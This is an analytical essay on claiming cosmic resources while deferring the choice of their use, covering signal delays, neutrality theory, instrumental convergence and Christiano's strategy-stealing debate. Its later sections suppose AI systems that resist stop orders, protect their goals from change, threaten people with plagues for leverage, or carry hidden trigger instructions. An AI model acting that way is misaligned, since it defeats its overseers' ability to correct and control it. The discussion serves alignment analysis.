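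Christiano's remarks on how likely this scheme is seem to conflict. He first wrote that ships were "fairly likely" to travel slowly enough for people to deliberate at home and then beam instructions out. In the next sentence he called "this" "pretty unlikely", though he thought it would probably be reasonably painless if everything else failed. He may have meant that the scheme would probably work but that people would probably never need it. The reader took him to mean that such schemes were unlikely, and concluded that he must expect a worldwide pause. Christiano responded to the point about the pause but did not clarify how likely he thought the scheme was.

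### How much time the voyage gives

Suppose a probe travels at speed v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light, to a target d light years away. It arrives after d/v years, while a radio message covers the same distance in d years. The message can therefore leave up to

d/v − d = d(1/v − 1)

years after the probe and still arrive with it. The table gives this window for the three speeds that Armstrong and Sandberg considered.

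| Target | Distance (light years) | v = 0.5 | v = 0.8 | v = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun | 4.25 | 4.25 years | 1.1 years | 16 days |
| A fairly near star | 100 | 100 years | 25 years | 1 year |
| A distant star in the Milky Way | 10,000 | 10,000 years | 2,500 years | 101 years |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | 2.5 million years | 625,000 years | 25,000 years |

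Biological humans could barely begin deliberating in the 16 days before a message has to leave for Proxima Centauri, but minds that think a million times faster could do over 40,000 years of thinking in that time.

If Alice misses the window, the probe can still wait for her instructions. After a debate of D years, the wait lasts D − d(1/v − 1) years, or zero if that number is negative, because the decision then arrives before the probe. With a three-hundred-year debate and a probe travelling at 0.8 times the speed of light, the wait is almost 299 years at Proxima Centauri and 275 years at a star 100 light years away. Beyond 1,200 light years there is no wait. At 0.99 times the speed of light, that distance rises to about 30,000 light years.

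The nearest stars therefore need the longest holding periods. A probe sent to Andromeda can spend the whole debate in flight, which helps Alice because it can't entrench anything at its destination before it arrives. Slowing her probes down would not give her citizens more time to decide, since a message sent after D years reaches the target D + d years after launch whatever the probe does. It would only shorten the probe's wait at the target, and Bob might get there first.

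Self-replicating probes make the wait matter more, because the first arrivals send out others. If the frontier moves at 0.8 of the speed of light and the debate lasts three hundred years, the probes will have reached every target star within 1,200 light years before the decision catches up with them. Alice's claim then covers a sphere 2,400 light years across, and most of the probes in it arrived before they had instructions for how to use it.

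A very small probe may also be unable to receive messages when it lands. A 30-gram payload can hardly include a large antenna, so the probe would have to build one from local material first. The senders would need to keep repeating the message until the antenna was ready, and the probe would have to use some of the resource before it could receive instructions for the rest.

### Where instructions stop arriving

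The formula assumes that the distance to the target doesn't change during the journey. That works well enough inside the Milky Way. Andromeda also always stays within reach, because gravity holds it in the same group as the Milky Way. But galaxies outside the group are receding.

Olson handles this by treating distance as a budget. The budget is the limit that Ord calculated for light leaving today, here taken as 16.6 billion light years. Everything a civilisation does uses up the distance that light could have covered in the same time. If a probe flies to distance R at speed v, it uses R/v. Each message between the probe and home then uses another R. The furthest distance at which the two can exchange n messages, one after another, is therefore given by

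R/v + nR = 16.6 billion light years.

The probe can eventually reach a distance of 16.6v billion light years (n = 0), but it can send a message home only from within 16.6v/(1 + v) billion light years (n = 1). Because volume is proportional to the cube of distance, n messages are possible in 1/(1 + vn)³ of the reachable volume.

| Speed of expansion | Share that can report home after arrival | Share that can report and get a reply |
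|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 50% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 6% |
| Almost 1 | 12.5% | 4% |

By the same arithmetic, if home waits until the probe arrives before sending any instructions, those instructions reach only the share in the middle column. For probes traveling at close to the speed of light, Alice's instructions would never reach seven eighths of the claims. She wouldn't even see that those claims existed, and Olson compares settling that region to settling the inside of a black hole.

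Instructions that leave earlier can go much further. A probe travelling at 0.99 of the speed of light could eventually get 99 per cent of the way to the limit. A message has to cover the same distance, so people at home can delay sending it only by the remaining 1 per cent. That margin is about 166 million light years, which gives them at least 166 million years to decide. Even the million-year debate that MacAskill once mentioned would finish before the deadline. Cosmic expansion is therefore a weak objection to sending a single decision after the probes.

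Distance is a strong objection to any plan that depends on discussion. By Olson's figures, the Milky Way could exchange at most about 2,770 messages with NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside our group, and around 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster. At the largest distances, even one exchange is impossible. Suppose Alice's citizens decide to fill galaxies with habitats but to leave any planet with native life alone. They will never learn which of the most distant planets have life, so they have to write a rule that covers what the probe might find, and something on board has to interpret it. A mistake in the original instruction may also be impossible to correct, because the correction would be sent too late to reach the probe. At these distances, Alice needs a delegate whose judgement she trusts as well as instructions.

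These limits assume that our current picture of the universe is right. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, a study of whether life could last forever, likewise concludes that less and less of the universe will be observable if a cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space, drives its expansion. But it allows that strong gravitational effects might let information cross apparent causal boundaries. Alice would be unwise to rely on that possibility when deciding whether to launch.

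### Proving that the decision is open

So far Alice has only had to reach her own probes. If she wants Bob to leave them alone, she also has to convince him that they will wait.

Suppose Alice promises that her probes will do nothing until they receive a message that both powers have agreed on. Bob worries that the probes will also obey a secret message from Alice alone. He can test them by sending sample messages, but a 256-bit secret trigger could be any of about 10⁷⁷ codes. Even if he had tried a trillion codes every second since the universe began, he would have tested almost none of them.

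Bob could read the probe's software instead. If it is short and checks a signature in a standard way, he can probably see what it does. But he can't tell from the public key who has the private one. If Alice says she split the private key among a council of citizens from both countries, she may still have a complete copy. If the probe runs on a trained AI system, Bob also has to predict how that system will behave in untested situations. The reader who proposed signed instructions doubted that bargaining partners could verify how a ship would react to any particular message, and thought the scheme might not work without a lot of prior coordination.

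Bob can solve part of this by making his own key and insisting that the probe require both signatures. He then knows that nobody else has his key, but he still has to check that the probe will enforce the rule. He would need to inspect its hardware, watch it until launch, and make sure every later copy will follow the same rule. Alternatively, the two powers could build the probes together and put delegates from both on board. Either arrangement requires Alice to let Bob into her shipyards before launch, and she turned to claim-and-defer because she couldn't get that sort of cooperation. Requiring two signatures would also give Bob a veto over how the resources are finally used.

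Watching the probes afterwards helps less the further they go. If one breaks its promise at a star 100 light years away, Bob finds out a century later, and any ship he sends takes at least another century to get there. If it breaks its promise too far away for any message to get back, he never finds out.

*Far Coordination*, an essay on how civilisations might cooperate across distances too great for communication, suggests that distant branches of one civilisation could honour each other's commitments and use digital signatures to verify them. A branch can tell from a signature that a commitment is genuine, but the other party can't tell from it whether the branch will keep that commitment.

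Doubt about whether a promise will be kept could be enough to restart the race. In the contest over a belt worth 92, Alice and Bob each gained 23 by competing and could have had 46 each by agreeing to divide it. Suppose Alice offers Bob half of a claim that her probes will hold while its use is undecided, and he gets nothing if she is lying. His expected gain from accepting is 46 times the probability that she is honest, so he should compete unless he thinks that probability is above one half. Even a sincere Alice may fail to persuade him, since a dishonest Alice would make the same promise.

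Her own citizens face a similar problem. Those who want wilderness have to trust the engineers who programmed the probes, and some of those engineers may want habitats and could have hidden an instruction to build them. If the probes are already 50 light years away when someone finds the instruction, a correction will take 50 years to reach them, and the engineers may have programmed them to ignore it.

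## Whether claimed resources serve every set of values

Even if Alice's engineers hid nothing, her probes wait as promised, and her citizens' decision reaches every asteroid, some of those citizens could still say that she took sides by sending the probes. People who wanted the belt left untouched lost something when the first sensor landed, but people who wanted habitats did not. Alice might reply that she only secured the belt and left its use open. The strength of that reply depends on what she means by being neutral.

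### Aim, justification and effect

Many liberal philosophers think a state shouldn't favour one view of how to live over another, but they have long disagreed about what that requires. Suppose a town builds a road through a valley to let ambulances through. A religious community lives there to avoid outsiders, and its young people start to leave once the road opens. The road was neutral in its aim if the council had nothing against the community. It was also neutral in its justification, because the case for faster ambulances doesn't depend on whether the community lives well. But it wasn't neutral in its effect. If the mayor had secretly hoped to break the community up, the aim would have been partisan, even though faster ambulances would still have justified the road.

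In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz distinguished a principle that restricts a government's reasons for acting from one that restricts the effects of its actions. Under the second, a government may not change anyone's chances of adopting a view of the good life, or of living by it, unless it also cancels out the change. Will Kymlicka later called these justificatory and consequential neutrality, and argued that liberals like John Rawls were committed only to the first. If people are free to speak and associate, they will compare ways of life, and some ways of life will lose followers. Rawls thought no government could avoid influencing which views last.

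Whether a claim is neutral in its effects also depends on what we compare it with. For someone who wants wilderness, Alice's sensors are a small loss if the belt would otherwise stay safe and untouched, but they may be a large gain if Bob would otherwise mine it. Alice will prefer the second comparison, but she could use it to excuse almost anything if what Bob would do were bad enough.

### Goods that almost everyone wants

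The best argument for Alice's neutrality is that resources help with nearly any goal. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they would be or what they would value. They can still choose, because they know they want what he called primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. He assumed a rational person would want more of these, whatever else she wanted. Alice's citizens are in a similar position, since they don't know what they will value when the debate ends. If the belt is a kind of wealth, each of them seems to have a reason to want it.

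Two critics attacked this assumption in 1973. Thomas Nagel argued that primary goods are more useful for some ways of life than for others. They suit a person who needs means to carry out her own plans, but do much less for someone who thinks people can live well only in a certain kind of society, because no amount of personal wealth will buy her that society. Adina Schwartz made a similar case in *Moral neutrality and primary goods*, using the example of a socialist who believes that people fulfil themselves through work and that wealth beyond a modest level would make his life worse.

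Rawls's partial answer was that nobody has to accept a larger share than she wants. The socialist can give his money away. But a citizen who objects to claiming the belt can't decline her part of it, because Alice takes it on behalf of everyone.

Someone could also defend primary goods by pointing out that people change their minds. A person who expects to revise her values has a special reason to want flexible resources, which is close to the case for claim-and-defer. This argument works well for undecided citizens but does little for those who are already sure, such as a citizen who believes on religious grounds that people belong on Earth. A claim might therefore be neutral between the things undecided people could come to want without being neutral between undecided people and those who have decided.

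The dispute over Rawls's primary goods continued for decades. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls tried to answer the charge that his theory was arbitrarily biased towards individualism. Kis (2002), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, still maintained that the veil needs primary goods to be neutral but can't make them so. Alice has the same problem, because her citizens' uncertainty stops them from favouring their own final values but doesn't make asteroids equally useful to all those values.

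### Goals drawn at random

Another argument for Alice comes from writing about AI. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom in 2012, that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same things as means to those goals, including survival, better technology and resources. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi needs energy, and so does one whose goal is to make paperclips. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.

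Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* points out that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates two claims. Having a resource may help with most goals, but it doesn't follow that pursuing it would be rational. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, yet he isn't likely to seek it, because he values the time it would take more than the money. If an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would just delay the milk.

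He then tested the second claim mathematically. He imagined an agent that gives a score to every way the world could turn out, and drew the scores at random so that every outcome was equally likely to score well. Given any two actions, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. So an agent with random goals that could either claim the belt or leave it alone would claim it half the time.

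When there are three or more options, some become more likely than others to be best. Suppose one option leads to a known outcome, while each of two others leads to one of four equally likely outcomes. If the outcomes' scores follow a bell curve, the option with the known outcome is best about 40 per cent of the time and each of the others about 30 per cent. Averaging four scores tends to produce a middling result, so the option with the known outcome is more often the best, and also more often the worst. It is hard to say how this applies to Alice, because her claim makes what happens to the belt depend less on Bob but more on a debate whose outcome nobody can predict.

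Gallow also found a bias towards actions that give an agent more choices later, which supports claim-and-defer more directly. Suppose the belt has three possible uses, each equally likely to be the best by an agent's values. If she can either commit to one now or keep the other two open, keeping them open is right two times out of three. But he stressed that this differs from a bias towards resources or power. More options also take longer to think about, and having them may make others resentful.

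Gallow mostly considers agents who can care about how an outcome came about, including their own part in it, though the even odds between any two actions don't depend on this. In the board-game proof behind strategy-stealing, an extra cross never hurts, because only the lines on the board count. People can also care about how a result was reached, so a citizen who values consent may give a low score to a future in which Alice takes the belt and then shares it fairly, but a high score to one in which everybody agrees first and ends up with the same shares.

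Human values, however, aren't random draws. People mostly want to be safe and fed, and to leave something to their children, so resources may help far more than half of them. The random draws show only that rationality doesn't guarantee this. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, citing Gallow, say the exact force of convergence arguments is still under investigation. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that such arguments need an account of what promoting a goal means. If promoting wilderness means making it more likely, Alice's claim promotes it when Bob is on his way, but may make it less likely when he isn't.

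Another item on Bostrom's list works against Alice. He expected most agents to protect their goals from change, since an agent that stops wanting paperclips will make fewer of them. Gallow also found a bias of this kind, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, denies that rationality requires agents to protect their goals. An agent that both gathers resources and protects its goals would claim the belt but would not want to defer, because deferring requires a willingness to change one's mind about what the resources are for.

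### Five aims and one claim

We can test the same claim, a set of sensors across the belt, against five aims that Alice's citizens might turn out to have.

Claiming resources now helps most with welfare at the largest scale. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) argued that an enormous amount is at stake in settling space on several theories of population ethics. If humanity has a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, with ten billion people in each century, the expected number of future people is about 10¹⁵. Each good life adds value on totalism, and future people also matter on averagism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare, because they so heavily outnumber us.

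Even so, these theories imply different uses for the belt. If ten billion people have a welfare of 8 each and Alice adds ninety billion at 5, total welfare rises from 80 billion to 530 billion, but the average falls from 8 to 5.3. On a strict person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for someone, so never creating those ninety billion people is no loss. For a citizen who believes this, the claim is mostly an expense, unless it protects people alive now.

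Whether a claim serves someone who wants to leave other worlds untouched depends largely on what counts as touching. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, quote rules for planetary parks that would forbid even an unmanned landing. Alice's sensors would break those rules as soon as they arrived, but an entry in a register would not. A citizen who only wants the asteroids to stay roughly as they are could accept the sensors as a way to keep others out.

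She may also disagree with the first citizen about what there is to protect. Gottlieb argues that only conscious beings can be better or worse off, so microbes on another planet would have no welfare to protect if they aren't conscious. He accepts that their scientific value could be a reason to leave them alone, but thinks it is outweighed by the value of settling space to reduce the risk of extinction.

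Preventing vast suffering gives Alice reasons both for and against claiming the belt. If Bob might fill it with suffering minds, her claim keeps him out. But her defences would also keep out anyone who came to stop her from doing the same. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) makes this point about star systems. Under defence dominance, the rest of the universe may be unable to stop a cruel civilisation. If each settled star had a one-in-a-million chance of coming under cruel rule, a civilisation with a billion stars should expect about a thousand cases. A citizen who puts preventing vast suffering first might therefore want Alice to make the asteroids unusable, so their use would no longer be left for later.

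Critics disagree about how serious this danger is. In Nautilus, Phil Torres argued that settling the universe could make humanity's destruction more likely, partly because of how rival powers behave. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, called this view largely flawed and raised the concern that such arguments would delay human flourishing in space. But it agreed that any strategy for space should consider the risk of vast suffering.

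Claiming the belt immediately violates the aim of fair shares with consent, unless everyone with a stake in the belt has agreed to the claim. Even if Alice later handed out equal shares, she would still have taken the belt without asking. Some citizens might accept consent given afterwards, but others would say that people aren't free to refuse when they are bargaining with someone who already holds the belt and has armed it against them. Waiting doesn't satisfy the aim either if Bob then takes everything.

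Finally, some citizens want to preserve small human communities, whether villages on Earth or modest settlements elsewhere. They need very little of the belt, so more asteroids hardly help them. The claim might protect them from Bob, but they would have to live under a power rich enough to hold the belt, and pay taxes towards it. Like the people in the valley with the new road, they could lose their way of life without anyone meaning them harm. Nagel's objection applies here too, because these citizens need a certain kind of society.

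Suppose five citizens, one for each aim, score what could happen to the belt during the debate. Each gives 100 to a belt that stays safe and unclaimed. If a citizen gives C to Alice claiming it with sensors and B to Bob taking it, she should favour the claim when the chance of Bob taking an unclaimed belt is above

(100 − C)/(100 − B).

The scores in the table are invented.

| Aim | Score if Alice claims it (C) | Score if Bob takes it (B) | Favour claiming if Bob's chance is above |
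|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare at the largest scale | 95 | 10 | 6% |
| Untouched worlds | 80 | 0 | 20% |
| Preventing vast suffering | 85 | 40 | 25% |
| Small human communities | 70 | 60 | 75% |
| Fair shares with consent | 20 | 10 | 89% |

All five agree about what the sensors will do. If they also agree that Bob's chance is 50 per cent, three of them want Alice to send the sensors and two don't. Their dispute is about values, and Alice has to settle it before she can hold the debate that was supposed to settle it.

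### A race that burns what it wins

So far Alice's claim has stayed small. Wei Dai's worry that rivals would use up the resources they compete for came from Hanson (1998), who asked in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* what kind of settlers would end up at the front of a long race.

In Hanson's model, colonists land at an oasis, such as a star, and build up resources there. They then launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. If a colony has resources R to spend on seeds and each seed costs C, it launches R/C of them. If only one in A survives the journey, the number of new colonies is

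G = R/(C × A).

Waiting longer raises R, while faster or tougher seeds raise C. Longer journeys raise A.

Suppose each colony at the frontier founds five more, so G is 5. Some colonists could launch sooner, or put more resources into faster seeds, and still found more than one colony each. They would reach the best oases before the others. Their own descendants could then outpace them in the same way. This stops only when G has fallen to 1, because anyone who went faster would found fewer than one colony on average and die out. By then a colony may grow enormously rich and spend all its wealth on seeds, of which one survives on average.

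A very small difference in speed could decide which group holds the more distant stars. Suppose one group travels at 80 per cent of the speed of light and saves half of every star's resources for later, while another uses everything and travels at 81 per cent. If we ignore the time spent at each star, the second group reaches a distance of 1,000 light years about 15 years earlier. Under defence dominance, that lead could be enough for it to hold every star from there on.

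In the model, this result can occur even if nobody wants it. The settlers may start with many different values, but those whose values lead them to put speed first take the frontier. Forethought worries that such a race would favour "locust" values, which aim only at acquiring and consuming more. A claimant who leaves stars intact while people deliberate gives up some speed, so the race also selects against claim-and-defer.

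Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Resources that can't support fast growth would survive, and he thought these might include most starlight and the mass in stars. Slower settlers could use them afterwards. But settlers moving at less than 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would reach less than half of its volume, and the first wave might already have used the materials that were easiest to build with.

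Preparing for the race could consume resources long before anyone leaves. In two versions of the model, settlers do best to stay at home until growth there slows down. Alice could therefore lose most of the solar system to industries preparing for the race, even if she never launched a starship.

According to Hanson, this requires that the settlers have varied values and enough independence to act on them, and that the race last long enough for selection to work. He also left out most forms of cooperation between colonies. In a later essay, Hanson (2008) made cooperation the central issue, arguing that whether our descendants ravage space or conserve it depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

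*Space races* points out that settlers in its model make many short hops, which gives selection many generations to act. If probes instead flew straight from one galaxy to another, there would be few generations, and competition might lead to different strategies. Forethought also doubts that anyone could quickly turn most of a star's energy into extra speed. So the waste could be small, but Alice would be relying on engineering facts that nobody knows yet.

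### What the machines use up

Even without a race, holding the belt takes materials. Some are easy to recover, such as the iron in a disused guard ship, which a later generation can melt down. But Elvis and Milligan count propellant and the material in habitats as lost, because rockets expel their propellant and people will go on living in the habitats.

Mining also destroys the way material is arranged. Refining a small asteroid that has barely changed since the solar system formed will erase its record of how the planets began, even if the refinery keeps every gram of metal. Citizens who want to build computers may not care, but a scientist or a wilderness advocate would lose what they valued in the asteroid.

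Solar collectors do the opposite, because they catch light that would otherwise be lost, which takes none of it from later users. The damage comes from building them. The Mercury plan described earlier would dismantle the whole planet, and a complete swarm closer to the Sun than Earth would darken the Earth unless its builders left gaps. Alice could in principle melt down the collectors afterwards, but she could never restore Mercury to its original state.

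Industry that copies itself makes all of this harder to stop. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can easily change a technology early on, but they can't yet foresee its harms. By the time they can see them, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Cars were easy to regulate when there were few of them, but nobody knew then what they would do to cities.

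Claim-and-defer postpones the decision about values, but Alice still has to make the engineering decisions at the start, when she knows least about their consequences. She must choose how her machines get energy, what they mine first and when they stop copying themselves. If she then waits three hundred years, several generations may grow up depending on those choices. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can easily correct once they discover a mistake, which favours a few sensors that can't reproduce over self-copying machines.

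With exponential growth, she would have little time between noticing a problem and the belt running out. The table shows how long an industry takes to use up the rest of a resource after using 1 per cent of it, and after using an eighth. The first row assumes growth of 3.5 per cent a year. The others use growth rates from the earlier discussion of the race around the Sun, the early growth in Stone's model and Kokotajlo's colony that doubles every month.

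| Doubling time | From 1% used to all used | From one eighth used to all used |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | About 130 years | 60 years |
| 7.5 months | 4.2 years | 1.9 years |
| 1 month | 6.6 months | 3 months |

A parliament might manage to stop an industry in 60 years. It could easily spend three months deciding which committee should look into it.

### Leaving seven eighths alone

A claim can also prevent this kind of loss. Governments often protect forests by taking control of them and banning logging. Similarly, if Alice can keep Bob out of the belt, she can protect it by keeping her own miners out too.

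Elvis and Milligan, who helped devise the wire on the lunar ridge, proposed that people develop no more than one eighth of the solar system and set the rest aside as wilderness. By wilderness they meant little more than an area closed to development. They thought this limit much less restrictive than it sounds. One eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times all the iron ore reserves on Earth.

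They chose an eighth because an exponentially growing industry that has used an eighth of a resource is only three doublings from using it all, and people tend to underestimate how fast those doublings come. The limit is meant to leave time to change to an economy that no longer needs more material each year. They also argued that people will find it easier to set a limit now than after they have come to depend on the resources. The limit is a practical response to Collingridge's dilemma, because people can apply it without knowing which harm an industry will cause.

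But the same fraction would leave Alice much less time if self-copying machines drove the growth. If her use of the belt doubled every month, she would have to stop at about one billionth of it to have thirty months left before it ran out. Limiting how fast her machines may copy themselves would protect the belt better than limiting how much of it they may eventually use.

She would also have to decide what to measure. The asteroid Vesta holds about a tenth of the belt's mass, so she could grind up all of it and stay within the limit. Or she could use up many small asteroids and leave Vesta alone. Both plans might consume the same mass, but a wilderness advocate could find one far worse. Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?* suggests that places of great splendour or scientific interest, such as the canyon Valles Marineris on Mars, might always stay off limits.

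The two authors mean the limit to be flexible. The first settlers on Mars might agree to leave most of it alone. If a large population later needed more than an eighth of the planet, it might protect a larger share of the asteroid belt in exchange. Milligan called the proposal "an invitation to dialogue". *Mars Environmental Protection* applies the principle to Mars and favours it partly because governments could easily turn it into policy.

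Trades like this could turn a reserve into a decision about final use. If Alice promises to leave seven eighths of the belt alone forever, citizens who want wilderness get most of what they want before the debate starts, and citizens who want as many happy lives as possible lose most of what they hoped for. If she promises to leave it alone only until the debate ends, the delay matters very little to the second group over such long periods, but the first group gets protection that may later end. A temporary reserve therefore suits claim-and-defer, although it is a much weaker promise than wilderness advocates usually want.

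Alice also doesn't have to appeal to the value of wild places to justify a temporary reserve. Elvis and Milligan tried to base their case on considerations that many ethical theories share, and running out of materials is bad under most of those theories. A citizen who wants computers and a citizen who wants untouched rock can agree that nobody should grind up the asteroids until the debate is settled.

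### How neutral a small claim can be

A small claim could be neutral in its aim if Alice wants no particular outcome and designs her sensors accordingly. But nobody else can see what she wants, and the mayor with the ambulances would describe his motives the same way an honest mayor would.

Claiming the belt now could come close to neutrality of justification. Alice can say that whatever her citizens decide, they will be better able to carry it out if the belt is still there. This argument doesn't assume that habitats are better than wilderness, or happiness better than the absence of suffering. It does assume that Bob is a real threat, that the claim will be cheap and easy to undo, and that a good decision later can make up for taking the belt without permission now. A citizen who believes in consent rejects the last assumption, and so does one who thinks nobody should land there at all.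 The justification is therefore neutral between views about what the belt should be used for, but not between views about who may take it or whether anyone should.

No claim could be fully neutral in its effect, because the five citizens start out needing different things from the belt. Alice could still make the effect less unequal by offsetting some of what she does, as Raz's principle allows. She could choose sensors that can't copy themselves, keep even those off a group of asteroids that wilderness advocates pick, and exempt small communities from paying for any of it. She could also invite everyone with a stake in the belt to approve the register before she sends any hardware. But if she promises that nobody will ever land on the protected asteroids, she has already decided what they are for. If she doesn't promise this, she has given the advocates only a delay.

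## The AI agents that make and guard the claims

AI systems will do most of the patrolling in the belt for three hundred years, and Alice has to give them a goal before anyone knows what the belt is for. A system designed to build habitats could judge each choice by how many habitats it will eventually build, but Alice's systems have no such measure. They have to seek resources that suit many uses, leave most of them unspent, and hand them over when her citizens decide what to do with the belt, even if the citizens decide to abandon it.

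It is hard to build a system that gathers resources well and stops for Alice but not for her rivals. A system that is very good at gathering may find reasons to continue after Alice tells it to stop, while one that stops for anybody will lose the belt to Bob. The strategy-stealing argument assumed she could have an AI that gathers as well as any rival and still obeys her. Christiano listed eleven ways this could fail. In a comment on his post, Lukas Finnveden sorted most of them into three groups: some goals make it easier to gather influence, the contest may not be zero-sum, and people want things besides long-run influence.

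### Goals that are easier to pursue

Christiano thought the most important failure was that people might learn to build smart AI systems without learning to make them want the right things. If every smart AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would work very well for someone who wanted paperclips, but people with other goals couldn't use the same strategy.

In a milder version, developers can build AI systems only for goals whose results they can check. They can count solar collectors, tonnes of iron or asteroids under guard, but can't easily count how many choices a belt still leaves open. This limit favours citizens who want a lot of something countable, such as habitats or computers, over those who care about consent or wild places. It also works against deferring, because Alice can't score a system on how well it has prepared for a decision nobody has made yet.

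Organisations can have the same problem. Suppose Alice sets up an agency for the belt and funds it according to how many asteroids it secures. Its managers will secure asteroids, including ones that her citizens would rather have left alone. Christiano worried that if big groups work much better when they chase short-term measures, society might end up pursuing some generalisation of those measures. He was less concerned about this than about AI, because most of a company's influence turns into wages and dividends for people who wanted money anyway, even if its 10,000 staff make it smarter than any one person, and because bureaucracies are bad at defending themselves. He expected institutions to stay weaker than people over the medium term. Alice's agency would have to stay weaker than people for three centuries, with AI systems as its staff.

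Simple goals are also easier to unite around, which gives an advantage to people who can state their aim in a sentence and expect it to stay the same. If Bob's allies all want as many copies of one machine as possible, they have little to negotiate once they hold the belt. Alice's allies may want habitats, wilderness or villages, and each has to worry that the others will take over the final decision.

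Christiano expected groups with different aims to get better at finding deals that benefit everyone, which would shrink this advantage. Dai replied that coordination could stay hard, especially across space, though he took both possibilities seriously. Even if Christiano is right, Alice's allies might learn to bargain well only after Bob's have taken most of the belt.

### Someone has to be alive to decide

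Claim-and-defer is built on a value that depends on living people to decide what the resources are for. If a rival kills Alice's citizens in year 80, her machines may still hold the belt, but her citizens can no longer decide how to use it. "Do what this person wants" is a simple goal for an AI only while that person is there to ask. A paperclip AI has its goal in its own memory and doesn't need anyone else to stay alive. Christiano pointed out that it could therefore threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people live on.

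He allowed that machines might sometimes be the weaker side, since they depend on a lot of complicated infrastructure. He also thought people could go into cold storage and be revived later if they had to. Most people would hate this, and he thought it almost certainly wouldn't be necessary.

An attacker could also leave the citizens alive and change what they want. Alice could protect them by cutting them off from outsiders, but people who hear only one another are unlikely to debate well. Ryan Greenblatt has accepted that keeping up with a rival might in principle require something like living in a bunker with little exposure to other people's ideas.

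Values that someone has already fully specified have an advantage, though they aren't necessarily bad values. A citizen who is sure she wants wilderness could program a guard to keep everyone out of the belt forever, and the guard would keep doing so even if she died the next day. Her undecided neighbours can't give a guard final instructions, so they have to use some of their resources to keep themselves safe and sane.

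### Threats and free riders

Taylor's theorem covers games in which the players' shares always add up to 1, so nobody can destroy the prize. If someone can destroy it, threatening to do so becomes a bargaining tool, and it works best for those who would lose least by carrying out the threat. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe would have an advantage. So would anyone who mainly wants other groups to have less.

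Finnveden added that small groups have less reason to spend resources on things that benefit everyone. Suppose Alice has 75 units of resources and an unaligned AI has 25, and one of them has to spend 10 to prevent a disaster that would ruin them both. Alice has more to lose, so she spends the 10 units. This leaves her with 65 of the remaining 90 units, or about 72 per cent, and raises the AI's share from 25 to almost 28 per cent. If she prevents five such disasters, she and the AI will have 25 units each. The more Alice cares about everyone's survival, the more easily the AI can leave the spending to her.

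Dai later offered a game to show that strategy-stealing can fail even for consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Only one of two players can win, and they take turns choosing whether to press a button, pass or surrender. A player who presses the button has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and otherwise both lose. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning. Alice values her own victory at 3 and Bob's at 2, because she would rather he win than nobody. Bob values his own victory at 3 and Alice's at 0.

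Alice has the first turn. If she passes, Bob will press the button, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than the 1.5 he can expect from passing. Bob pressing it would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to Alice. Pressing it herself is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so she surrenders.

Nobody takes any risk in this game, and no other outcome would suit both players better. Bob still gets everything, because Alice cares what happens if she loses and he doesn't. She would fight if she valued his victory at less than 1.8, so a citizen who was certain about habitats would be harder to intimidate. But someone who has deferred her decision will probably value his victory fairly highly, since for all she knows Bob's plans are as good as anything her own citizens will come up with.

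Greenblatt replied that if people almost completely solve alignment, the contest is mostly unit-sum for those who care mainly about resources in the long run. He made an exception for dangers such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a different state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle it reached. Another participant thought that people mostly use strategy-stealing to look for specific reasons why it fails, and said that only two of Christiano's eleven reasons came from games not being zero-sum. These replies concern how often Alice will face a game like Dai's. If she does face one, negotiating well doesn't help her, because only Bob can make a credible threat.

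### Obeying without losing

Dai also raised a more basic objection in 2019, in the comments under Christiano's post. He saw a fundamental tension between deferring to a person's present wishes and competing successfully over the long run. He argued that Alice would make many mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, so an AI that respects whatever she wants at the moment would do worse than one that plans for a fixed long-term goal.

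He used chess as an example. A player facing a superhuman opponent may see that it is building a better position and still have no idea what to do about it. The player could catch up only by letting his own AI, which was simply trying to win, choose every move. But everyone knows what winning means in chess, while Alice has no final aim she could give her AI.

Christiano answered that a present wish can be very broad. The user could ask the AI to make money and make sure the user stays in control of it, or, better still, to acquire flexible influence, rather than ask for something as narrow as "start a car company". When Dai suggested that a rival might have a plan Alice's AI couldn't observe or understand, Christiano said her AI wouldn't need to watch the rival, because it could use the same procedure the rival used to find the plan. At worst, if Alice's AI understood nothing about her,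 it could look for a strategy that helps with many different long-term goals.

Dai wasn't satisfied, and pointed out that Christiano had earlier described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" to mean narrow ones when arguing that an AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano explained that he had meant the narrow systems as a step in training. The system that people used would learn from an even smarter AI, and would serve what they would want on reflection. The discussion had become confusing enough that another commenter listed six ways in which a preference could be short or long.

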